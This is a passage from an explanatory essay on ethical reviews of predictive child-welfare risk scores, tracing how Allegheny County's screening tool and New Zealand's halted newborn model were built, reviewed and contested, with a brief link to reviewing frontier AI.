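# Ethical review of predictive tools before deployment: the record in child welfare and what it suggests for more capable AI

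## What ethical review before deployment is, and how child welfare risk scores work

In an ethical review before deployment, people outside a tool's development team assess in writing whether an organisation should use the tool, and under what conditions. Since 2012, several governments have commissioned such reviews, or used impact assessments and public consultations that serve some of the same purposes, before introducing predictive risk models into child protection. These statistical models use past records to estimate how likely a future event is for a person or family. In child protection, the event is often a child's removal from home into foster care, and staff receive the estimate as a score.

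Some of these tools went into daily use and others never got past planning. Where the paperwork survives, we can compare what reviewers wrote beforehand with what happened afterwards, which is rarely possible for automated systems. Developers and governments now face a similar decision about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and have a shorter record to go on.

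### One referral, from the phone call to the court

Child protection agencies in the United States received 4.365 million referrals, or reports that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child, in the 2024 federal fiscal year. They screened in 47.1 percent, meaning they took them up for an investigation or a milder response, and found 532,228 children to be victims. These federal figures are reported in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). Deciding whether to screen a referral in or out is known as call screening, and agencies often do it without visiting or speaking to the family (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, 2018).

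Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive risk model at this stage since August 2016. The model, called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, has an unusually full public record, so the county's procedure is a convenient example.

Suppose a teacher in Allegheny County phones about a seven-year-old who keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. State staff first decide which legal category the allegation falls into. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse, whatever the risk score. The teacher's report alleges neglect, so it falls into a category where the county can choose whether to investigate. That category made up 79 percent of referrals in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

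*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the rest of the process. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county. A call screener gathers what the teacher knows and looks up the household in the county's data warehouse, which links child protection files to jail, court and other public records. The screener enters their own rating of risk and safety before running the tool. The tool displays a number from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, or a label at the extremes. A supervisor reviews the recommendation.

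A referral is labeled "high-risk protocol" when any child on it scores above 17 and at least one is 16 or younger. The county investigates these referrals unless a supervisor overrides the default. A low-risk protocol, which at first covered 4 percent of referrals, recommends screening out low-scoring referrals that involve only older children. Staff use their own judgment for all other referrals.

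If they screen the family in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home and talks to teachers and relatives. The investigator does not see the score, which is used only in the screening decision, and has to finish within 60 days. Based on the findings, the investigator and a supervisor may close the matter or open a case. An open case can mean monitoring, voluntary or compulsory services or, often as a last resort, a court order to remove a child.

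Before August 2016, screeners made the same decision on professional judgement alone. They had the records but little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not tell whether screeners had checked them. Reading the full history of everyone named on a call could take hours. Screeners also did not normally learn what happened to the families, so they had little chance to improve. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the county screened out 52 percent of reports between April 2010 and May 2016, and that 53 percent of the children in those reports had a new allegation within two years. Of the children it screened in, 13 percent entered foster care within two years.

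### How past records become a number from 1 to 20

The second version of the tool shows the method best. Its developers describe it in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). They started with 82,211 records, one for each child on each referral between April 2010 and July 2014, and kept the 45,801 from referrals the county had investigated. Each record had 451 variables, such as the child's age, the number of recent referrals and the months a parent had spent in the county jail. It also showed whether the child entered foster care within the next two years. The developers fitted the model to about 70 percent of these records and used the rest to test it.

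Fitting a model of this type means finding weights. The log-odds of removal are a weighted sum of the variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability of removal, each x describes something about the child or household, and each b is a weight chosen to bring the estimates close to past outcomes. The method, LASSO, penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, and here 126 variables kept a nonzero weight. The weights do not represent causes, so if earlier referrals were associated with removal in the county's files, they can raise the score whether they signal danger or agencies simply watch known families more closely.

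When one child who later entered care is paired at random with one who did not, the child who entered care has the higher estimate in about 76 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The developers had reported a somewhat better figure for the first version but later found it too high. Siblings from the same referral could be split between the training and test records, so the tool was partly tested on referrals it had been trained on.

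Screeners see a score from 1 to 20, never the estimate p itself. To set the scale, the developers rank the estimates for a reference set of children and divide the ranking into twenty bands, each with five percent of the cases. A new child's score is the number of the band that the child's estimate falls in. Chouldechova and colleagues, several of whom developed the tool, concede that the choice of a 1-to-20 scale was "not a principled decision".

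A score of 20 is a rank, but it is easy to misread as a near-certainty of removal. In the test data for the second version, around 55 percent of referrals that scored 20 ended in removal within two years. For the first version, the share was below half, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the tool published by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. The steps between scores are also uneven, so two children who both score 19 can differ more in estimated risk than a child who scores 6 and a child who scores 10.

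In the last step, the highest score of any child on the referral becomes the household's score, and it is the only score the screener sees. The ACLU audit describes a hypothetical family in which the alleged victim, aged five, scores 5 and a fifteen-year-old sibling scores 18, so the whole referral falls under the high-risk protocol. Scores of 18 to 20 are defined to cover 15 percent of children, but they put 24 percent of referrals under the protocol in 2019, largely because one child's score is enough to qualify the whole referral.

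### Removal as a stand-in for maltreatment

An agency wants to know whether someone will seriously harm a child. No database records this directly, so developers choose a proxy outcome, a recorded event that tends to accompany such harm. Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for choosing removal of the child from the home: it is directly observable, and they consider it a good sign of severe maltreatment. Call screeners also do not decide on removals, so there is less risk that staff who trust the score will cause the event it predicts.

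It is easy to confuse the proxy with the target. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the score on its current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". But the model estimates the likelihood of removal, which is an action by an agency and a court. Some children suffer harm that no official notices, and courts can remove children who would have been safe at home.

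A poor proxy can itself cause harm. The first version of the tool also predicted re-referral, meaning whether someone would report a screened-out child again. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped that half of the model for the second version. High scores could come from custody disputes in which the parents kept phoning the hotline. Referral was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model of future referrals tended to over-represent Black children.

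To check whether removal corresponds to real injury, the same team compared scores with records from the main children's hospital in Pittsburgh. Children with a high-risk referral had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital encounter for an injury. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89), but the result is fair evidence that the score reflects more than agency habits. The team also used cancer as a placebo outcome, because a measure of abuse risk should not predict it. The score did not clearly predict cancer across all children, but among non-Black children the odds were 1.68 times as high, with a confidence interval that excludes no effect. The score may therefore reflect something broader than abuse, perhaps poor health or heavier use of that hospital.

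Another difficulty is that developers can train the tool only on children whom the county investigated, because nobody knows whether investigating the others would have led to their removal. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The tool nonetheless scores every child on every referral, including children from the kinds of families whose referrals screeners used to reject. Its accuracy for those children is partly extrapolated from the children who were investigated.

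The ACLU goes further in its audit and asks what an "error" means when the tool predicts an agency's own future action, which the tool may itself influence. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest sorting such objections with an "oracle test", which involves imagining a model that predicts removal perfectly and seeing which objections remain. Complaints about accuracy would no longer apply, but people could still doubt whether removal is the right target and whether intervening would help the child.

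### What the errors look like, in invented numbers

In a made-up example with proportions not far from real ones, 10,000 children are referred, and 800 of them will enter foster care within two years. The tool flags the 500 children with the highest risk estimates, the top five percent.

| | Removal follows | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | 275 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 575 | 8,925 | 9,500 |
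| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The 275 children who are flagged but not removed are false positives, and the 575 who are removed but not flagged are false negatives. Accurate statistics can make this tool look good or bad. A flagged child is more than five times as likely as the average child to enter care (45 percent against 8), but most flags are wrong, and the tool misses 72 percent of removals. Its overall accuracy is 91.5 percent, slightly below the 92 percent it would reach by flagging nobody.

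Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the agency flagged the top 2,500 children and caught 480 of the 800, false negatives would fall from 575 to 320, while false positives would rise from 275 to 2,020. Allegheny's actual protocol is closer to this lower threshold. In the developers' test data, a little under half of the flagged referrals ended in removal (Vaithianathan and colleagues give 43 percent in their text and 47.6 percent in their table), and the flag missed about 46 percent of the referrals that ended in removal.

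Studies of the tool count errors in different ways. Rittenhouse and colleagues apply the terms "false negative" and "false positive" to the screening decisions made by staff. They define a false negative as a referral that staff screened out but that was followed by a removal within six months. They use two definitions of a false positive, an investigation with no removal in that period and an investigation that substantiated no allegation. The difference matters because an investigation that ends without a removal may still have brought the family some help.

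### Why the same error rates can be acceptable or not

Whether an agency should use the tool depends in part on what a flag leads to, which the table does not show. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes a voluntary programme for parents of newborns. If a flag leads to an offer of help like this, which parents can decline, the 275 false positives are mostly unneeded offers, though some parents may mind that an agency scored them at all. If it leads to an investigation, 275 children go through an official inquiry into their home. In Pennsylvania an investigation for neglect cannot put a parent on the state's child abuse register, but it can end in an open case. If a flag led straight to removal, hardly anyone would defend the tool. These harms have to be weighed against the harm to the 575 children the tool misses. *Leveraging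 Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the same dilemma at the hotline, where investigations burden families but a child can die if a danger is missed.

The verdict also depends on how well people decide without the tool. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that screeners choosing 500 children by judgement alone would catch 150 of the 800. The tool then finds 75 more children with the same number of investigations, and spares 75 families an investigation that would not have led to a removal. If the screeners would have caught 260, the same tool makes things worse. *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall, Sage and colleagues, 2023) summarises decades of research in which caseworkers' decisions remained unreliable and varied with the worker, the organisation and the political climate. Allegheny's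 ethics reviewers relied on a similar comparison, approving the tool largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives available at the time.

Still, a more accurate prediction does not guarantee a better outcome. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, separate four things that people tend to run together: the prediction, the category an organisation makes of it (such as "high risk"), the decision someone takes, and the outcome. They cite a widely used hospital model for sepsis that looked accurate on its maker's figures and then missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis in an outside check. Even a model that passes such a check ranks people by risk. What an agency with limited staff may need to know is who would benefit, which Raji and colleagues write as

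E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

the expected difference, for a person with characteristics X, between the outcome if the agency steps in, Y(1), and the outcome if it does not, Y(0). The child at highest risk need not be the child whom an investigation helps most. Past records show only one of the two outcomes for each child, so no amount of testing on old data can fully answer the question.

### Who examines a tool, and with what power

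"Review" covers several activities that differ in who conducts them and what they can stop. The table shows the usual arrangement, though practice varies.

| | Who does it | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Outside experts, whom the agency often picks and pays | Ideally before the decision to deploy | Advice, unless the agency has bound itself to follow it |
| Impact assessment | Usually the agency itself, on a set form | Before use, and again after major changes | Whatever the law or policy behind it provides |
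| Consultation | The agency or a facilitator asks; families, workers and communities answer | Before or during development | Political pressure, seldom a veto |
| Technical audit | Developers, hired analysts or outside critics | On old data before launch, on live data afterwards | None of its own; outsiders also need access to data |
| Trial | Researchers working with the agency | Once real cases are available | Strong evidence on effects; the agency decides what follows |

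An audit can establish how often the tool is wrong and for whom, but it cannot answer the questions that remain after the oracle test, which belong to ethics review and consultation. A trial measures whether the tool changes what happens to children. In the field experiment behind *Better Together?* (2025), for example, Grimon and Mills gave child protection workers randomised access to a score. A trial has to expose real families to the score, so anyone reviewing a tool before deployment must judge it without the best evidence about it. The most useful thing a reviewer can do may be to insist on a trial.

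Allegheny County commissioned several of these separately. *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) lists in its contents an ethical analysis by two academics, the county's reply, a process evaluation by a consulting firm and an impact evaluation by two researchers. Having the recommendations and the county's answers in separate documents by different authors makes it easier to trace the influence of a review.

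### Four tests, and the trouble with giving credit

To show that a review changed the design or the plan, one needs the version from before the review, the recommendation, and a later version that differs in the recommended way. An agency's statement that it welcomed the review is weak evidence, as is a recommendation to do what the agency had already announced.

Ethical approval often comes with conditions, such as staff training or limits on who may see the score, and these can lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. Allegheny County replaced its original model in November 2018 and updated the new one two months later, and a condition written for one version does not automatically carry over to the next. Conditions also guard against function creep, the later use of data or a score for purposes beyond those first approved, which can happen years after the review.

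An ethical review can be judged partly by whether it foresaw the problems that came to light later. A warning that "data may be biased" deserves little credit because it fits nearly any outcome. A correct warning deserves more if it named the mechanism, the group affected or the point in the process where trouble would arise, since it could have turned out wrong. Problems that the reviewers missed are also part of the assessment.

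An ethical review can stop a tool's deployment only if it arrives before launch and a person with authority has agreed to heed a negative verdict. The review should preferably be published too, so that ignoring the verdict has consequences. Even a perceptive review can fail to meet these conditions. A review can also have the power to stop a tool and rightly let it go ahead, so a tool's launch doesn't prove that the review lacked that power.

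Even with good documents, it is hard to tell how much a review changed what an agency did, because no one can observe what the same agency would have done without it. Comparing agencies that commissioned reviews with agencies that did not is little help. If the reviewed tools turn out better, that may be partly because agencies willing to pay for outside criticism were already more careful. Such care does not seem to be universal. Of the 15 studies of child welfare algorithms from 2010 to 2020 that Hall and colleagues examined, fewer than half considered ethics, equity or bias, or involved the people affected in the design.

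Other distortions run the opposite way. Developers who expect a critical review may drop their worst idea beforehand, and no report will record it. Tools that were abandoned partly because of a review are also the least likely to have left a methodology report, a published reply or an evaluation. The ACLU audit cites a 2021 count in which agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered predictive tools, but only about 11 states had a jurisdiction using one. The counts don't show why the others weren't using one. Some may still have been deciding, some may have lacked money or data, and some may have acted on an objection.

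## New Zealand, 2012–2015: a newborn risk score that was reviewed and then halted

The New Zealand case is the earliest of these, and unusually many of its documents are public. In 2011 the government estimated that 163,000 children, or 15 percent, could be considered vulnerable, and argued that services were reaching them too late. The Ministry of Social Development, which then ran both the welfare benefit system and the child protection agency, commissioned economists at the University of Auckland to find out whether its records could be used to identify children at risk. Rhema Vaithianathan, who later worked on the Allegheny tool, led the team. In an October 2012 White Paper, the government promised to develop and trial a model, subject to a feasibility study, according to *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022), a teaching case for public servants.

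### From benefit families to every newborn

The first version of the model covered only families on benefits. The team linked benefit and child protection records for 57,986 children who were born between January 2003 and June 2006 and had been in the benefit system before the age of two. These children accounted for about a third of all births in that period. The model used 132 variables, such as the parents' criminal records and the time a caregiver had spent on unemployment benefit. It gave each child a new score from 1 to 10 at the start of each benefit spell, for instance when a partner moved in or out.

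The proxy outcome was a substantiated finding of maltreatment by age five, meaning officials had recorded clear evidence of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse. In the test data, 48 percent of the children who scored 10 had such a finding, compared with about 2 percent of those with the lowest score (Dare, 2013, *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*). The model ranked pairs of children correctly about 76 percent of the time, much like the second Allegheny model.

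The team also forecast the model's effect, assuming that the state would offer intensive help to every family scoring 9 or 10, that half would accept, and that the help would prevent 46 percent of the expected maltreatment. On those assumptions, the programme would prevent 280 cases for every two years it ran. About 37 percent of the flagged children would have a maltreatment finding without help, so at $8,210 per family each prevented case would cost 8,210 ÷ (0.37 × 0.46), or roughly $48,000. The 46 percent came from an American home-visiting programme, the Nurse Family Partnership. Researchers had been able to test its effect on substantiated reports at only one site. The forecast therefore depended at least as much on how well the home visits worked as on how well the model predicted maltreatment.

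The ministry's own analysts then built a version for newborns, described in *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014). Adding birth registrations raised coverage to an estimated 94 percent of newborns. New Zealand agencies had no common identity number, so the analysts matched people by details such as name and date of birth, under strict rules. When they checked a random sample, they found links they had missed but no case of merging two people's records. Under the White Paper's plan, a high-scoring child's details would go to a local Children's Team of professionals, who might offer the family support.

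| | Auckland model, 2012 | Ministry's newborn model, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Children scored | Those in the benefit system before age two | About 94 percent of newborns |
| Event predicted | Substantiated finding by age five | Substantiated finding by age two |
| Group flagged in the worked example | Scores 9 and 10, about 5 percent of all children | Top 5 percent of 2007 births |
| Flagged children with a finding by age five | 37 percent | 31 percent |
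| Share of all children with findings whom the flag caught | 37 percent | 32 percent |

Of the 3,114 newborns in the top five percent, 2,163 had no finding of maltreatment by age five. So 69 percent of the flags were false positives, although the model left 96 percent of the children with no finding unflagged. Some of the children counted as false positives had probably been maltreated without anyone recording it. The analysts expected four in ten of the flagged children to have a finding by age ten.

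The researchers also tried to predict physical abuse alone, and hospital admissions for injuries linked to maltreatment, but concluded that neither was feasible. These events were rare, and the models performed worse. The score could rank newborns by their chance of any official finding of maltreatment, but could not identify those most likely to be badly hurt.

The analysts left out ethnicity because it added little accuracy. Even so, Māori children made up 69 percent of the 3,000 highest-scoring newborns, compared with 61 percent of the children with a finding by age two. Children in families on benefits were over-represented by more, at 92 percent compared with 79 percent. The analysts could correct the Māori share by running separate models without a notable loss of accuracy, but they doubted that any adjustment would correct every imbalance at once.

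### Dare's review and the screening principles

The Auckland team had recommended a full ethical evaluation before anyone used the model. The ministry gave the job to Tim Dare, a philosopher at the same university, who finished in September 2013. He accepted the developers' accuracy figures without checking them and left legal questions aside. He concluded that the model was "ethically justified provided the recommendations below are addressed".

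Dare argues mainly by comparing the model with the available alternatives. Social workers already misjudge families, intruding on some who need no help and missing children in danger, so he asks whether the model would do better. He treats no single right as decisive, since a parent's right to privacy can conflict with a child's right to protection.

Writing for the World Health Organization in 1968, Wilson and Jungner set out ten conditions that any disease-screening programme should meet. For a more exact test, Dare applied a version of these conditions that other researchers had adapted to predictive risk models.

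| Adapted condition | Dare's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. The event is an important problem | Met |
| 2. Some intervention can reduce the risk | Arguably met, on mixed evidence |
| 3. Resources exist for scoring and for prevention | Doubts about the capacity of services |
| 4. There is time to act between score and harm | Met |
| 5. The model is accurate enough | Met |
| 6. The public finds the model acceptable | Some concern likely to persist |
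| 7. The agency understands how maltreatment develops | Met, though the model does not identify causes |
| 8. There is a policy on whom to help | No decision yet, but a basis for one |
| 9. The cost is in proportion | Met |
| 10. Scoring is continuous | Met |

Dare thought these ten conditions were necessary but not sufficient. His example was the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, which had seemed to meet them all. About 75 percent of men above the usual cutoff did not have cancer, and a positive result led to a biopsy, which left about a third of men with at least moderately unpleasant symptoms. American analysts estimated that screening 1,000 men for a decade would prevent at most one death, while about 50 men would suffer complications from treatment. Dare thought the child maltreatment model compared well. Its share of false positives was lower, at 63 percent, and he saw no reason to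 expect comparable harm from the help that would follow.

That comparison holds only if a flag leads to an offer of help, not an investigation. Dare knew this and recommended that families be free to refuse. He argued that courts restrict people's liberty after finding that they have broken a legal standard, whereas a high-scoring family has done nothing wrong. He added that people tend to resist help that the state forces on them, and that compulsion would fall hardest on minorities.

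Dare had the most difficulty with the second condition. On one reading, officials who discover a need must be able to meet it. He found this a poor reason against screening, because people in need are no worse off when others learn of their need. He preferred a second reading, in which screening imposes burdens such as stigma and so must bring benefits that outweigh them. He then reviewed six programmes that had shown some success against maltreatment and found a weakness in the evidence for each. Reviews of the field found stronger evidence that home visits improved parenting than that they reduced abuse. Dare counted those wider benefits and judged the condition arguably satisfied. This is the most generous step in his review, since the developers had counted only prevented maltreatment in their business case.

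Dare's 17 recommendations included voluntary engagement, access to scores for senior staff only, and training against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits a first impression. Some of the recommendations added little that was new. Dare's footnotes show that the ministry already planned to keep other routes for identifying children and was already looking into scoring all births. The developers had also already said that voluntary services would raise far fewer ethical concerns.

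Three outside philosophers and ethicists refereed the review. In a report on *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, one of them, Archard (2013), praised the review's thoroughness and found its conclusion warranted "on the grounds the ethical review limits itself to considering".

### The separate review for Māori

Dare told the ministry that he lacked the expertise and standing to assess what the model would mean for Māori, so the ministry commissioned a second review. *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling to Identify New-born Children* (Blank, Cram and colleagues, 2013) used Te Ara Tika, a research ethics framework based on Māori custom. Its four principles concern relationships, sound design, cultural and social responsibility, and justice. For each, the framework distinguishes minimum standards from good and best practice. The reviewers set best practice aside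 as unobtainable because it requires Māori control, and a government department would run this tool.

Their most specific warning was about what they called hyper-vigilance. Social workers and other professionals would see more of a flagged family, and so would be more likely to find maltreatment. That could rescue a child, or it could lead to false accusations and wrongful removals, and Māori would be most affected either way. They also pointed out that Māori families see child protection in light of removals over several generations, so the stigma of a flag could outlast the case.

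They also warned that the model would flag roughly 2,000 Māori newborns a year, which could take up the entire Māori workforce in preventive services and leave nobody for other Māori babies. They asked the ministry to analyse the gaps in services first, then consult Māori widely, including iwi (tribes), and develop a Māori-centred process for getting support to the families the model flagged. Without such a plan, they argued, families would suffer the harms of being identified and receive none of the benefits.

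The panel was not fully independent because it included Dare, whose review it was extending, and Vaithianathan, who had developed the model. The two also co-wrote a 2014 article on whether reducing poverty would be enough to address maltreatment. The article appears in a reading list in VINE's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*. However, the ministry sent the Māori review to outside readers, including Blackstock (2013), who wrote *An Analysis of the Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling* from a First Nations children's organisation in Canada.

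Blank and colleagues neither approved nor rejected the tool. They wanted consultation to wait for a firm proposal, though they saw that a government with detailed plans might be reluctant to change them. In their text, as updated in January 2015, they still call the tool "only a theoretical possibility" and report little opportunity to consult iwi. By then the ministry had drafted a study of every baby born that year, applied for ethics approval and withdrawn the application.

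### The privacy assessment and two opposed scientific reviews

The Ministry of Social Development wrote the privacy impact assessment itself and discussed it with the Privacy Commissioner's office and two ethics committees, according to its *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*. The assessment covered the research, including the feasibility study, and the analysts recommended another before any working system. The National Ethics Advisory Committee, which had separately advised the health minister on sharing identifiable health records for this work, recommended opening the data to other approved researchers. The ministry did so through the national statistics agency and scheduled its own copy for deletion in December 2015. Wider access has scientific value but also risks function creep.

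In November 2014 the ministry applied to a health and disability ethics committee for approval of a new study, and attached two scientific reviews it had commissioned to give differing views. McLean reported on both reviews in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, using documents released under New Zealand's Official Information Act.

Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, said the whole study should stop. He argued that abuse in New Zealand stemmed from poverty, violence, mental illness and drug use, and that predicting it slightly better would be an "excuse for inaction". He called the data sub-optimal and said that, because much abuse goes undetected, the model could at best reproduce what the agency already knew, including its biases. It might also draw attention away from families with the means to hide abuse or contest a finding. He thought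 it made little sense to reserve help for the highest-risk families, because the available programmes improved health and schooling more widely.

Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work at the University of Melbourne, found the proposal "very compelling". He expected the model to reduce individual bias and help where resources were scarce. But he warned that successful targeting could erode universal services and advised testing each type of maltreatment separately. The Auckland team had compared separate models with a combined one in 2012 and found no significant difference.

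Pierse's objection about targeting challenges a central part of Dare's case. Dare had rejected intensive help for everyone partly because it would burden families at no particular risk. Yet he defended false positives partly because intensive help might benefit the families wrongly flagged. Both can be true if these families tend to have other serious needs, which is plausible given the variables in the model. But neither man had evidence on how such families would respond to the visits.

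Emily Keddell, a social work researcher at Otago, published a related critique in 2015, *The ethics of predictive risk modelling in the Aotearoa/New Zealand child welfare context*. She argued that the model could turn social problems into failings of individual families, and that nobody had clearly shown that its benefits outweighed the problems it raised with privacy, consent and stigma. She also suggested more ethical ways to use it. A 2015 post on the blog Reimagining Social Work called predictive risk modelling "a simple and seductive idea". Keddell's criticism is strong because the outcome in the data is an agency's finding, and length of time on a benefit was one of the main predictors. It does not show that social workers are less inclined to blame families when they decide without the model.

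### A study that would score babies and wait

The proposed study would have given a risk score to every child born in 2015, about 60,000 babies. The ministry would have linked data on the children, their parents and their siblings every week or fortnight for two years. It would then have checked how many of the high-scoring children came to the authorities' attention. Some district health boards would also have listed the babies whose parents they considered candidates for intensive help, so that researchers could compare the boards' judgement with the model's scores. The ministry asked the committee to hear the application in private.

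Nobody would have acted on the scores. Child protection staff and police would have responded to referrals as usual, and every family would have kept its ordinary services. In the programme that Dare had reviewed, by contrast, a high score was supposed to lead to an offer of help. He had written that authorities who identify a risk are obliged to respond to it, and his thirteenth recommendation asked the ministry to manage its resources accordingly. The ministry's own application listed the identification of high-risk children without a routine response as one of the study's ethical problems.

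Anne Tolley had just become Minister for Social Development when she received the briefing paper. She was asked only to note progress, but she wrote "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats" beside the passage on the study and ordered an immediate stop. The ministry withdrew its application before the committee could rule.

The public learned of this in July 2015. Tolley told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that she had arranged for the paper's release, notes included, so that it would not "go underground". The Children's Commissioner, Russell Wills, said the intentions were good (RNZ, *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'*, 2015). But he understood that officials would not intervene when risks were high, and said "no ethics committee in New Zealand is going to wear that".

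### Was "lab rats" fair?

Dare replied in an opinion piece, which appears in full beneath Crampton's 2023 column *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*. He called the phrase inflammatory and misleading. He wrote that the study was observational, so no child would lose a service or undergo anything new, and that the ministry would have collected the data in any case. He acknowledged difficulties, such as the near-impossibility of getting consent from so many families, and accepted that an ethics committee might have refused the study. But he objected that a comment in a margin had pre-empted the committee.

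Dare was right about the facts of the design. Tolley took the paper to mean that the ministry would withhold services from high-risk children for two years, but Bukowitz and O'Loughlin say that was never the intention. Wills seems to have had a similar impression to Tolley's, so his prediction about ethics committees carries less weight.

A narrower version of Tolley's objection still holds, however. RNZ reported that the briefing paper conceded that information about a very high-risk child could sit in the system without anyone requesting it or acting on it. If such a child had died, the ministry would have had to explain why it had calculated the risk at birth and done nothing. Vaithianathan raised the same objection to the study. She had "great concerns" about waiting and watching, and doubted that it would teach researchers more than past records could. Susan Morton, who led a study following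 7,000 New Zealand children from before birth, said her own team made sure services reached families who seemed to be at risk.

The ministry could have avoided much of the problem by waiting until 2017 to score the 2015 babies, using only the records available at their birth. This would have tested the tool's accuracy without giving officials warnings about children in the meantime. It would not have given the ministry a trial run of a working system, which was one of the study's purposes, but an ethics committee might well have proposed it anyway.

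In interviews in 2021, Tolley gave broader reasons. She thought academics and officials had designed the tool with little sense of life in the affected communities, and she could not imagine what a social worker would say at the door of a flagged family. She also said she could have named the ten families in her electorate who most needed attention. That was also a prediction, and nobody had measured its accuracy. Her concern about the visit was stronger, because the Māori reviewers had asked for a plan for that step and the ministry did not yet have one. Brendan Boyle, who ran the ministry at the time, later agreed that it should have built up the minister's understanding gradually and won social workers' support.

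### What the reviews changed and what the minister decided

The ministry credits the feasibility study and the ethics reviews with its decision to test the model at intake, New Zealand's equivalent of call screening, in a simulation with old cases. The timing partly supports this. The plan that Tolley stopped already included work on intake decisions alongside the newborn study, so the idea of working on intake did not come from her. The claim that the reviews led to the staged approach is weaker, because the 2012 White Paper had called for careful, staged development before Dare began writing.

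It is harder to tell whether ethical review changed the plans for data access. In December 2014 the ministry told Tolley that a live system would keep no list of high-need children. It would work by "ask and answer", combining a child's records only after someone had made a referral and an intake social worker had requested them. This goes further than Dare's recommendation to share scores as narrowly as possible, but the ministry's advice came just after the minister's refusal, which gave officials a strong reason to retreat regardless of what Dare had recommended. The best-documented effect of any review is modest, namely that the research data were opened on the recommendation of the National Ethics Advisory Committee.

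Tolley made the decision to end the newborn study. Pierse had recommended the same thing, but there is no sign that his review prompted her. In her own account, she stressed instinct and her reading of the briefing paper. Dare and the Māori reviewers could only advise. The ethics committee could have refused approval, but it never got to decide.

The reviewers had anticipated some of the trouble. Dare expected public unease to persist and urged the ministry to prepare the media for an easily misrepresented subject. The warning about hyper-vigilance was specific enough to test, but the tool never went live, so there is no evidence from New Zealand on whether the warning was right or whether the ministry would have met the reviewers' conditions.

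After the halt, the ministry received approval for a much smaller test using about 20 anonymised historical cases. Researchers would compare the decisions of intake workers who saw the model's score, and of those who didn't, with an expert panel's view. So few cases might show how workers handle a score, but they are far too few to show whether children would be safer. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin treat Tolley's intervention as the end of the tool in New Zealand.

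The decision to halt the tool was still disputed in 2023, when Crampton, an economist, wrote that one bad ministerial decision had driven the researchers to America. He credits their tools there with cutting hospitalisations of children by a third. But the American work he describes helps staff respond to a call about a child, so it supports the intake version of the New Zealand plan better than it supports scoring every newborn.

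In June 2026 the country's Independent Children's Monitor reopened the question of early help, though without proposing a new model. LiveNews.co.nz's *One quarter of young Māori with reports of concern about their safety* (2026) reports its figures. Māori were 27 percent of young people but 68 percent of those in care. Among young Māori referred in the past year, a quarter had at least ten earlier referrals. The monitor's chief executive, Arran Jones, blamed a "front door" that does not provide the right support early enough. The agency hardly needs a prediction to know that something is wrong when a child has ten referrals, which supports Pierse's call for more help rather than better forecasts. A supporter of the model could answer that a score at intake might have given some of those children priority at their second or third referral.

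## Allegheny County, 2016–2017: the ethics review of the Family Screening Tool and the county's response

In autumn 2014, around the time New Zealand's newborn study ran into trouble, several of the researchers behind its model won a contract with the Department of Human Services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The department had asked for ideas on how to use its linked records, and it chose the team led by Rhema Vaithianathan from 15 proposals. By mid-2015 the county and the team had decided to use a predictive risk model at the child abuse hotline.

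Two academics then reviewed the ethics of the plan: Tim Dare, who had reviewed the New Zealand model in 2013, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has written about errors in professional judgement. Their review, *Ethical Analysis* (2017), found the tool "ethically appropriate", subject to their recommendations. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the review, the county's reply and the developers' methodology report together as *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

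### The tool as the reviewers saw it

Dare and Gambrill commented on two papers that the developers had written in February and March 2016, one about the model and one about racial disparities. They did not examine a working tool. In the design they summarise, a call screener looks up everyone named in a referral, and within a few hours the tool links their records and produces one score for the whole referral.

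The deployed version still included the re-referral model alongside the removal model. The developers explain in the department's 2017 package that they started with more than 800 variables and kept 112. Those kept included a count of drug- and alcohol-related treatment records for everyone on the referral, and whether the alleged perpetrator had ever been on juvenile probation.

The county also decided that a removal score of 18 or more would trigger a "mandatory screen-in". This early form of the high-risk protocol covered about a quarter of referrals. Dare and Gambrill describe a score that helps screeners decide, and mention only in passing that high scores might lead to mandated home visits. So they approved the tool without assessing the mandatory screen-in, the rule that gave a score its most direct consequence.

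### Finished before launch, published after it

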